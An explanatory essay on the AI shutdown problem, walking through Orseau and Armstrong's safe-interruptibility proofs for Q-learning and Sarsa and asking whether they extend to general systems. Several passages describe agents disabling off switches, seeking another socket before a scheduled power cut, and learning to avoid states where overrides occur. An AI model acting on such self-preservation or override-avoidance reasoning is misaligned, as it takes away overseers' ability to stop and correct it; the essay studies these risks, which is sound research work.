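# Do proofs that simple learning agents can be safely interrupted carry over to general AI with an off switch?

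## What is the off-switch problem, and what would carrying a proof over mean?

The off-switch problem, which researchers more often call the shutdown problem, is how to build artificial agents that do useful work and do not resist when people shut them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for such resistance, gives almost the same definition. In this research, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. An off switch is any means by which people can stop it, such as a button, a typed command or a cut in the power supply. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing spoke of controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later researchers asked whether a capable machine would let people turn it off.

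In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute gave a partial answer in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They proved that certain learning agents, some of them very simple, do not end up avoiding interruptions by a human operator. Unlike those agents, a general-purpose AI can take on many kinds of task, and it can work out that it has an off switch and what happens if someone uses it. These differences may matter a great deal. Whether the proofs carry over to such a system depends on what they assume and exactly what they establish.

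### How a reinforcement learning agent works

The proofs concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects cans. At each step the robot is in one of two states, high battery or low battery, and takes one of three actions: search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching is the better way to find cans, but it runs the battery down, and if the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot.

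Researchers usually write such a task down as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards, and the chance of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that the present state and action must contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward. The can robot would violate this condition if its battery drained faster after a long day but its state recorded only whether the charge was "high" or "low". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, warns that badly chosen states, a changing world or an incomplete view of the world can all break the model's assumptions. A theorem about MDPs then no longer applies, even if its proof is correct.

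A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Comparing two policies requires a single score for a whole stream of future rewards, and the usual score is a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a can collected three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of a can. The value of a state under a policy is the average of this sum over everything that could happen when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy. The value of an action is the same average when the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy.

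Many agents learn by estimating these values from experience and then favouring the actions with the highest estimates. A planner instead uses a model of the world to predict what each course of action would lead to, so it can reject an action it has never tried. Neither design has a special rule about off switches. A switch affects the agent's choices only through the sum above, because every later term is zero if someone shuts the robot down for good.

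### Why an agent may gain by avoiding its switch

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) recalls that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!" Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had given the best-known reply in a 2008 talk. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so actions that let people turn it off score very badly by its own measure, and it will act to prevent them. Omohundro held that the argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

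Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for Scientific American. He concluded that a robot whose only instruction was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* repeats his shorter version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

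Even a small chance of shutdown can make it worthwhile for the robot to disable its switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee n steps from now and nothing for anything else, and that there is a chance p that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value of its errand is (1 − p)γⁿ. If it first takes one step to disable the switch, and this always works, the coffee is certain to arrive, but one step later, for a value of γⁿ⁺¹. Disabling the switch is therefore worth more whenever p is greater than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a two per cent chance of shutdown is enough. If the trip takes ten steps and the chance of shutdown is one in five, disabling the switch yields 0.90 and leaving it alone yields 0.72.

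This calculation doesn't involve a fear of death or a wish to survive. It is therefore a fair reply to the view, which *The Off-Switch Game* also reports, that an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation. But the example assumes that the robot is physically able to disable the switch, that it has learned or predicted what disabling does, and that nothing else in its reward counts against doing so. If tampering reduced its reward by 0.5, the ten-step robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

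Researchers disagree about how much these conditions matter. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he added that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people prefer. Staying switched on can then serve one goal but damage another, so the agent won't necessarily pursue it. I think the simple argument is safest as a claim about agents with a narrow goal and no competing one.

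### Three different demands

Asking an AI system to "accept its off switch" can mean at least three things, and a system can satisfy one while failing the others.

Safe interruption can mean that the agent does not learn from past interruptions to avoid later ones. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person must stop the robot and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the step of going out, which earns no reward, the interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work from 1 to 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the designers still value the outdoor boxes more. It learns this just by averaging its rewards, without any concept of a switch or plan to evade anyone.

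The request can also mean that the agent does not plan to avoid a shutdown that it foresees. Imagine a coffee robot that nobody has ever stopped, but which reads on a noticeboard that staff will cut its power at six. If it can model the consequences, it can look for another socket at half past five. No past interruption taught it to do this, so fixing how it learns from interruptions would not obviously help. In an email to Business Insider, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), Orseau wrote that an agent that can predict its shutdown "will try to resist so as to get its reward". But the 2016 paper left interruptions that are scheduled or announced in advance to future work, with the comment that these "may require a completely different solution".

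Finally, people may want the agent to keep the switch working. A robot that never avoids an interruption or plots against a shutdown might still unplug the radio receiver that carries the stop signal because it needs the socket. Keeping the switch working is part of corrigibility, the wider property of accepting and supporting correction by people. The criteria for corrigibility that Thorstad takes from Nate Soares and colleagues include a tendency to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break. Thorstad also sets out a narrower formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. This formulation does not require the agent to repair safety measures.

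### Interruption and shutdown

An interruption is a temporary override, after which the agent goes on acting and learning. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the operator's signal temporarily replaces the agent's own policy with an "interruption policy", which might make a robot step back from a cliff or stop all motion. To the agent, it looks as if it had chosen those actions itself. Shutdown means stopping the system for good, or until people restart it. People blur the two in ordinary speech. The person in the warehouse example "shuts down" the robot in the rain, but this is an interruption because the robot soon goes back to work.

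An agent that is interrupted loses a few terms of its discounted sum of rewards, whereas one that is permanently shut down loses all the remaining terms. It can also learn from an interruption, because it is still running afterwards. It cannot learn from a permanent shutdown, so an agent that avoids its first and only shutdown must have foreseen it or picked up the habit elsewhere, for example in training runs where people stopped and restarted it many times.

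It also affects which behaviour people should ask for. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. This suits the warehouse, because such a robot keeps going out for boxes. It suits a planned shutdown less well, because an agent that behaves as if no shutdown were coming has no reason to resist one, but also no reason to save its work or hand over an unfinished job. For scheduled interruptions, Orseau and Armstrong also wanted this kind of preparation.

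### The "big red button" of 2016

News reports left out most of these distinctions. Orseau and Armstrong had written in their abstract that an operator might sometimes need "to press the big red button", and reporters picked up the phrase. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* said the study determined how to stop an algorithm or robot that had gone rogue. Newsweek went further and wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world, or at least humanity, from an AI apocalypse". Business Insider was more careful, reporting that some algorithms already had the property, others needed modification, and the researchers did not know whether every algorithm could easily acquire it.

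El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues extended the idea to several agents learning together in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and called the label misleading. They wrote that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge" and that the difficulty lies in training an agent that does not learn to avoid its use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, had presented the original paper in similarly modest terms, as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility.

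The correction was right about the paper, but the remark about kill switches fits a single robot in a laboratory better than today's AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no red button exists for AI today, because the strongest systems run across many computers and turning off individual servers may not stop them. Building the switch has thus become a problem too, but Orseau and Armstrong studied how an agent behaves when people already have a working switch.

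### What it takes for a proof to carry over

A proof about a simple agent carries over to a general-purpose system only if two conditions hold. First, the proof's assumptions must be true of the larger system, or someone must find other assumptions that support the same conclusion. For example, a theorem may require the agent to try every action in every state again and again. A system running in a hospital or a power grid might be unable to do that, in which case the proof would carry over only if a weaker requirement were enough. Second, the theorem must establish the property people need. Even if an advanced system were guaranteed not to learn to avoid interruptions, it might still plan against a shutdown or fail to keep its off switch working.

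The sceptical argument in *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it cannot help with an AI that foresees being switched off before it has ever happened. A sufficiently intelligent system that is trying to bring about some future outcome will realise that it has to keep running to do so, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown that does not come from past interruptions.

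Orseau and Armstrong proved that designers can make even an idealised agent, one that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, safely interruptible. The hopeful argument is that if such a powerful learner need not try to stop people from overriding it, then intelligence does not inevitably lead to resistance, and engineers may be able to make general-purpose systems safely interruptible too.

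## What was proved about interrupting simple learning agents?

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that learns to stay indoors even though its reward is correct. People bring it in from the yard when it rains, and its data doesn't distinguish these interruptions from the effects of the yard itself. An agent that learns from such data can estimate its average reward accurately and still learn the wrong behavior.

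The bias does damage only when it changes which action comes out best. If it rained on only one trip in five, the outdoor average would be 0.8, still above the 0.6 for indoor work, and the robot would keep going out.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that Orseau and Armstrong point to, gives a counterexample to the obvious repair of deleting the data from interrupted episodes. An agent chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. If we ignore the discount, which is the same for both, *a* is worth 1/3 on average and *b* is worth 1/2, so *b* is better. Some histories that begin with action *a* pass through a state in which a person always interrupts, and these are the ones with poor outcomes. Once the designers delete them, only the good outcomes of *a* remain, and its estimated value rises to 2/3. The agent then picks the worse action and is interrupted more often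 than before. The error can persist even if the person interrupts nearly always instead of always.

### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong keep all the data but redefine an interruption as the operator's signal taking over the robot's choice of action. In the warehouse story, by contrast, the rescue in the rain is an event in the world that stops the robot after it has set out to fetch a box. Suppose the robot is outside and the override makes it drive back empty-handed, for which it earns nothing. That action earns nothing on dry days too, so the robot has learned something true about it and nothing about what fetching a box would have earned.

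This doesn't quite fit a person who picks the robot up and carries it, since being carried isn't one of the robot's own actions. To use the framework, the designers would need a signal that makes the robot take itself indoors. Orseau and Armstrong also say that the idea solves only half the problem. Depending on its learning rule, the robot may still learn that it tends to come back from the yard empty-handed, and so rate going there lower.

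An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might return 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or an operator sends a signal by remote control, and 0 otherwise.
- The interruption policy, written σ here, is the rule that takes over from the agent's own.
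- The number θₜ (theta), also between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the takeover happens at time t.

If π is the agent's own policy, which the paper calls the base policy, then the agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) σ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

The left-hand side is the chance that the agent takes action a after history h. Suppose the operator is sending the signal, so I = 1, and θ = 0.9. Suppose also that the interruption policy always stops the robot, and the robot's own policy would stop it one time in ten. The chance that the robot stops is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. When the signal is off, I = 0 and the robot follows only its own policy, so the chance is 0.1.

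Together, θ and I give the chance that the override happens once someone has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong note that θ is not the chance that somebody presses it. Both θ and I are part of the agent, not the environment, like a component that the designers install. A value of θ = 0.9 therefore means that the button fails one time in ten by design.

The framework makes a fresh random draw at every step to decide whether the override takes effect, so holding the button down usually overrides the agent within a few steps but may not keep overriding it. With θ = 0.9, there is a one in a thousand chance that the override fails three steps in a row, but only about a 35 per cent chance that it works ten steps in a row.

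The only reason to let the button fail occasionally is that the agent has to explore. If people always stop the robot in some state, it never finds out what its other actions there would lead to, so it may never learn the best policy for a world without interruptions. But people also need a reliable button, so Orseau and Armstrong require θ, the probability that the button works, to approach 1 over time. The agent must still explore forever, and much of the technical work is showing that it can do so as the button becomes more reliable.

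### The definition of safe interruptibility

After an agent has run for a long time with interruptions, we can compare the reward its policy would earn if the interruptions stopped for good with the reward the best possible policy would earn from that point on. If the difference shrinks to zero as the interrupted run gets longer, the interruptions have left no lasting bias.

To put this in symbols, let Vₜ(π) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect from time t onwards if it follows π with no further interruptions, starting from whatever situation its interrupted behaviour has led to. Let π* be the optimal policy for the task. Then π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy σ, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 and for which, with probability 1,

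Vₜ(π*) − Vₜ(π) → 0 as t → ∞.

This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average of the difference over all the steps so far goes to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

This standard is demanding because it covers every interruption policy. Even if people force the agent into behaviour that is useless or harmful for its task, its own policy must still become optimal. El Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to computer systems that keep working when one participant behaves in the worst possible way. They summarise the aim as having the agent learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

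The definition also requires competence. A robot that moves at random is unaffected by past interruptions, but it doesn't meet the definition because it never comes close to the optimal policy. Because the definition is asymptotic, an agent could satisfy it and still avoid the yard for its first year.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems give no assurance about an agent whose reward people want to rewrite. Armstrong's *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016) describes interruptibility as safe policy change and uses "corrigibility" in a narrow sense for safe value change. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) makes a similar distinction. Earlier work on "utility indifference" aimed at systems that would neither resist nor encourage changes to their final goals, whereas Orseau and Armstrong dealt with people overriding an agent's everyday actions.

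### Why the agent with the most reward is the unsafe one

Orseau and Armstrong begin with agents that already know their environment. They prove that the optimal policy π* is safely interruptible by showing that when π is π*, the difference in the definition is zero at every moment, whatever θ is. Designers could therefore let an agent learn without interruption until it had found the optimal policy, and add the button afterwards. This helps little with an agent that has to keep learning in a changing environment, because people will need to interrupt it while it learns.

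They then define the int-optimal policy as the one that earns the most reward given that the interruptions will continue. An example with two states, s₁ and s₂, shows what is wrong with aiming for this policy.

The agent starts in s₁, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to s₂, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves it in s₁. In s₂, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

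Without interruptions, the best policy is to take a every time. This earns 1 at each step, for a total value of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

With interruptions, the agent's first a still earns 1. The next step takes place in s₂, where the agent earns 1 with probability 1 − θ and nothing with probability θ, and the discount halves the result. Now suppose, generously, that nobody interrupts after that and that the agent earns 1 at every later step. Those steps add 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The value of always choosing a is therefore at most

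1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2.

When θ is 0.5, this upper limit is 1.75, and a larger θ lowers it. The true value is below the limit if interruptions continue after the second step.

An agent that always takes b in s₁ earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It never enters s₂, so the button never affects it.

| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with θ = 0.5 | Value as θ approaches 1 |
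|---|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 2 | at most 1.75 | at most 1.5 |
| Always take b in s₁ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The formula shows that once θ is above 0.4, the int-optimal policy is to take b forever. If the interruptions then stopped, the optimal policy would be worth 2 from s₁ and the int-optimal policy only 1.8. This difference of 0.2 is the same at every step, so neither it nor its average shrinks. The int-optimal policy therefore fails even the weak form of the definition.

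This agent accepts 0.1 less reward at each step to stay out of s₂, the only place where people can override it. It does this only because it is good at collecting reward under the conditions it faces, which include those overrides. Engineers who compared agents by how much reward each collected with the button installed would therefore choose the one that avoids the button.

### Two learning rules

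Q-learning and Sarsa are for agents that don't know their environment in advance. Both keep a table of estimated action values, with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the quantity in square brackets. Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

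Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa's name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy, even if the agent is following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. In the 2016 paper, both agents usually take the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) they pick an action at random to explore.

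The two-state example shows how this small difference matters. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions. Then Q(s₂, a) is 2, and Q(s₂, b) is 1, because b earns nothing now and the later rewards, worth 2, count for half. The agent takes a in s₁, earns 1, and arrives in s₂, where the override makes it take b. Q-learning moves its estimate for a in s₁ towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the override. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the override happens on half of the visits to s₂, the average of Sarsa's targets is 1.75. The value of b in s₁ is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so a Sarsa agent will come to prefer b there.

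Random exploration affects Sarsa in the same way, even when nobody interrupts. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on the method, describes a robot whose best route passes the top of a flight of stairs, where a random step could be dangerous. In the section's numerical example, an agent can go up or right from its starting state. When 20 per cent of its steps are exploratory, Sarsa's value is 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up. At 10 per cent, going up has the higher value, at 13.95 compared with 13.04 for going right. Q-learning's values are 19.48 for right and 23.28 for up, regardless of the exploration rate.

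Sarsa's caution is useful near a staircase, because a fall will break the robot whether it chose the step or took it at random. The same caution is a fault when the agent is being interrupted, because the designers don't want it to count interruptions as a drawback of the task.

### Why Q-learning passes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, in the strong sense, under the usual assumptions for convergence. The task must be an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These rates are large enough in total to correct any initial error but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.

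The agent's behavior must meet two more conditions. Its own policy must become greedy in the limit, meaning that ε falls to zero and the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state forever, even though people are interrupting it.

The proof first has to show that endless exploration is possible when the button becomes more and more reliable. Suppose that on the nth visit to a state the agent explores with probability ε = c/√n, and that θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1. In the worst case, people press the button on every visit. The agent can then be sure of a chance to try a particular action only if the button fails, which has probability c′/√n, and the agent also explores, which has probability c/√n, and its random choice falls on that action, which has probability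 1/m if there are m actions. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least

cc′ / (mn).

This chance becomes tiny as n grows, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. By an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, an event whose chances add up to infinity in this way will happen infinitely often, so the agent never stops trying the action.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) had used this argument in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* for agents that nobody interrupts, which could explore with probability c/n. Orseau and Armstrong make the probability of exploring and the probability of the button failing each shrink as 1/√n, so that their product shrinks as 1/n. If each shrank as 1/n, their product would shrink as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the agent might try an action a few times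 and never again.

The schedule is slow. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, after 10,000 visits to a state the button still fails one time in a hundred, and the agent's guaranteed chance of trying a given action is only one in 20,000. The paper also allows a schedule based on total time, θₜ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start, and the theorem still holds, but the agent may then take far longer to learn about whatever people keep interrupting. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules for several agents, explain that the slow rates protect against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and they expect that faster rates could work in practice.

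The proof next has to show that the table converges to the right values. If the Q-learning update is averaged over the states that might come next, it becomes an operation H that turns one table, q, into another:

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average over s′ of max q(s′, a′)

(The paper omits γ from this formula, apparently by mistake, since its update rule includes it.) Applying H to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was, so only one table stays the same under H. That table, Q*, holds the true value of each action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. Each real update is a noisy sample of H, and earlier convergence theorems establish that the agent's table approaches Q* as long as the agent keeps updating every entry.

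None of θ, I and σ appears in H. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry, and so how quickly the estimates settle, but not the values they settle on. As El Mhamdi and colleagues explain, the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action, and the Q-learning update uses nothing else. Since the agent's own policy becomes greedy, it ends up choosing the best actions according to Q*, and the difference in the definition goes to zero.

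The argument still holds if the agent's state includes whether someone is pressing the button. Q-learning would value the state "outside, button pressed" by the best action available there, as if the agent were free to take it. The agent could therefore have complete information about the button in its table and still learn no reason to avoid it.

Part of this foundation now has a computer-checked proof. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Zhang's reason was that proofs in this field are delicate and that serious errors have got past peer review. The checked theorem covers an agent whose policy stays fixed and keeps visiting every pair of state and action. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 theorem needs a policy that changes, because ε, θ and the estimates all change with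 time. In 2025, Zhang listed Q-learning with a changing policy, as well as Sarsa, among the harder cases that remained to be done. The Lean proof therefore doesn't cover the 2016 theorem, though it doesn't cast doubt on it.

### Why Sarsa fails, and how to repair it

Singh and colleagues had shown that Sarsa also finds the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the policy it follows becomes greedy. Interruptions break the second condition. As θ approaches 1, the agent's behaviour in any state where people keep pressing the button approaches the interruption policy, whatever its own estimates are.

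Orseau and Armstrong show that the interrupted Sarsa agent still converges, but to different values. These satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average over s′ of [θI(s′) Qσ(s′) + (1 − θI(s′)) max Q(s′, a′)]

where Qσ(s′) is the average value of the actions that the interruption policy would take in s′. The proof again relies on a shrinking difference between tables, with an additional error from random exploration that disappears as ε falls. But θ is now inside the formula, so the estimates include the cost of future interruptions. They are correct estimates of how good each action is for an agent that people will go on interrupting.

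In the two-state example, this leads Sarsa to the int-optimal policy, which stays in s₁ and falls short by 0.2 forever. This counterexample proves that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible in general. But Sarsa can still make the same choices as it would without interruptions if they are too rare, or reduce reward too little, to change which action is best, as in a warehouse with little rain. Its estimates will still be lower.

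The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, changes one term of the update. The formula looks the same as before:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

But a′ is now drawn at random from the agent's own policy in s′, so it may differ from the action the agent actually takes. Suppose again that the agent arrives in s₂ and the override makes it take b, which has a value of 1. Safe Sarsa samples from the agent's own policy and nearly always gets a, which has a value of 2, so its estimate for a in s₁ moves towards 2, as it does with Q-learning.

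Orseau and Armstrong prove that this works by observing that the averaged update is the same as for a Sarsa agent that nobody interrupts. The update no longer depends on θ, so the table converges to the same values with or without interruptions. This still requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and its own policy to become greedy. Under those conditions, the values are optimal and Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

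Safe Sarsa still estimates the value of the agent's own policy, including its random exploration, so it keeps Sarsa's caution near the stairs while ε is above zero. It also shows that an agent can ignore interruptions without learning about the best policy, which Q-learning does learn about. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later confirmed that whether a method is off-policy or on-policy doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will ignore interruptions.

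Before the paper came out, Armstrong concluded from results like these that it is generally not too hard to find a method that suits a particular agent. In the paper, he and Orseau are more cautious and leave open whether every learning algorithm has an easy repair. They also acknowledge that the theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the environment, so they also proved the weak form for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments.

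## Do the proofs hold in worlds that cannot be fully explored?

Orseau and Armstrong proved their theorem about Q-learning for a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can always get back to any state and tries every action in every state again and again. None of these assumptions holds for a chatbot, a coding agent or a surgical robot. Some of the failed assumptions invalidate the proof, while others leave it valid but remove most of its meaning.

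### Situations that never recur

A Q-learning agent corrects an estimate by returning to the same state and trying the same action again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that a chatbot can't do this, because a person in conversation never returns to the same state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues similarly write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

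New states can also keep the button from becoming reliable. In one of the 2016 schedules, an override works with probability 1 − c′/√n on the nth visit to a state. If every state is new, n is always 1, so the probability stays at 1 − c′, which is zero when c′ = 1. The alternative schedule, which depends on total time, makes the button reliable, but the agent still can't refine its estimates for states it will never see again.

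### Mistakes that are final

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show why researchers like this assumption with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. Without outside help, it can find out which is which only by trying one, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

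An off switch alone violates the assumption if people can use it to shut the agent down for good, because the agent can't reach any other state after that. The assumption also fails if the agent can damage its stop-signal receiver beyond repair.

Much of the proof still holds. An agent that keeps exploring a finite world with traps will end up in a part of it that it can't leave. It keeps trying every action there, so its estimates for that part still converge, and it satisfies the definition of safe interruptibility from wherever it is stuck. The agent loses access to everything outside the trap, but the definition doesn't count that loss.

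### Endless exploration

The agent must keep trying every action, even in states where people always interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong give the edge of a cliff as one example of such a state. Suppose the robot has four actions there, including driving forward, and people trigger an override on every visit. With c = c′ = 1, on the nth visit the override fails with probability 1/√n, the robot explores with probability 1/√n, and its random choice is "forward" one time in four. The chance of a fall is therefore 1/(4n), even if the robot's estimates never favour driving forward. This adds up to about 3.6 falls on average over the first million visits, and the total grows without limit as visits continue. The theorem depends on those falls happening and on someone putting the robot back after each one.

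If the designers forbid such exploration, an estimate that starts too low may stay too low. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove a general form of this dilemma in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They show that, without further assumptions, any algorithm facing the possibility of irreparable mistakes either asks a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

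### A separate entry for each case

No table could hold an entry for every possible sentence or camera image. Modern systems therefore use function approximation, in which a formula or neural network with adjustable weights calculates the estimates. Each update changes the estimates for many situations at once.

Sharing weights between situations undermines the step in the proof that makes interruptions harmless. With a table, interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry but not the value the entry settles on. With shared weights, they can change that value too. Suppose a robot's formula gives the same estimate for a dry yard and an icy one. Going out is worth 1 when the yard is dry and 0.2 when it is icy, and staying in is worth 0.5. If the robot tries both kinds of yard equally often, its estimate for going out settles at 0.6, so it goes out. Now suppose people override three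 out of four of its attempts to enter the dry yard. Only a fifth of its remaining trips are to a dry yard, so the estimate falls to 0.36 and the robot stays indoors. The interruptions have taught it to avoid the yard, even though its learning rule is off-policy.

The estimates may not settle at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Baird's counterexample, a small problem in which learning can diverge even though the formula is linear. The cause is the combination of function approximation, off-policy learning, and bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another), known as the deadly triad. Off-policy learning makes Q-learning safe to interrupt when it uses a table, but here it contributes to the instability. Engineers made Q-learning with neural networks stable enough in practice by replaying stored experience and using a target network, a copy of the estimates that changes more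 slowly.

Theorists have restored some of the lost guarantees. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) proves that the weights eventually stay within a bounded set when the formula is linear. But bounded weights can still rank the actions wrongly. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a modified version of linear Q-learning that is provably stable, up to an error from the formula's limited ability to fit the true values. Neither result guarantees the optimal policy that safe interruptibility requires.

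### A correct reward

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, though they acknowledge that this is difficult. They mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. If people interrupted a Q-learning version of this agent every time it paused, it would still value the pause as highly as before, because the theorem guarantees that interruptions have no lasting effect on its estimates. The guarantee that stops an agent from learning to avoid places where it gets interrupted would also stop this one from learning that people object to the pause. People would have to correct the reward or keep overriding the agent.

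More learning makes this worse, because an agent that meets the 2016 definition approaches a truly optimal policy. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) warn in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that such a policy could be catastrophically misaligned, since it would maximise the reward as written at the expense of what the designers intended.

### Learning after each interruption

The definition concerns the limit of endless learning, so the agent has to keep learning after each interruption. A permanent shutdown leaves no later steps to compare. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a system whose designers train it, freeze its weights and then release it. Any bias that remains when the weights are frozen is permanent, and the theorem doesn't limit its size.

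Continued learning may not be enough either if the environment changes. Orseau and Armstrong assume an MDP that doesn't change and learning rates that shrink towards zero. With a learning rate of 1/n, an agent that has updated an entry 10,000 times moves it only a ten-thousandth of the way towards each new target. If the value of outdoor work then changed abruptly, the agent would need about 10,000 more observations to get halfway to the new value.

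### An agent for every deterministic computable world

Orseau and Armstrong present a theorem about a much more powerful agent to address the objection that their results cover only toy cases. This agent learns in every deterministic computable environment, meaning any world in which a program could work out the next observation and reward from the agent's past actions. Such a world can have infinitely many states, change its rules over time and contain traps, but it can't contain true randomness. The rainy warehouse therefore qualifies only if the weather follows some computable rule.

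The obvious candidate for such a theorem was AIXI, an idealised planner that Marcus Hutter defined and that no computer could run. AIXI gives some initial weight to every computable environment, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong decided against using it because its standard of optimality depends entirely on the initial weights and it can stop exploring too soon to find the best policy.

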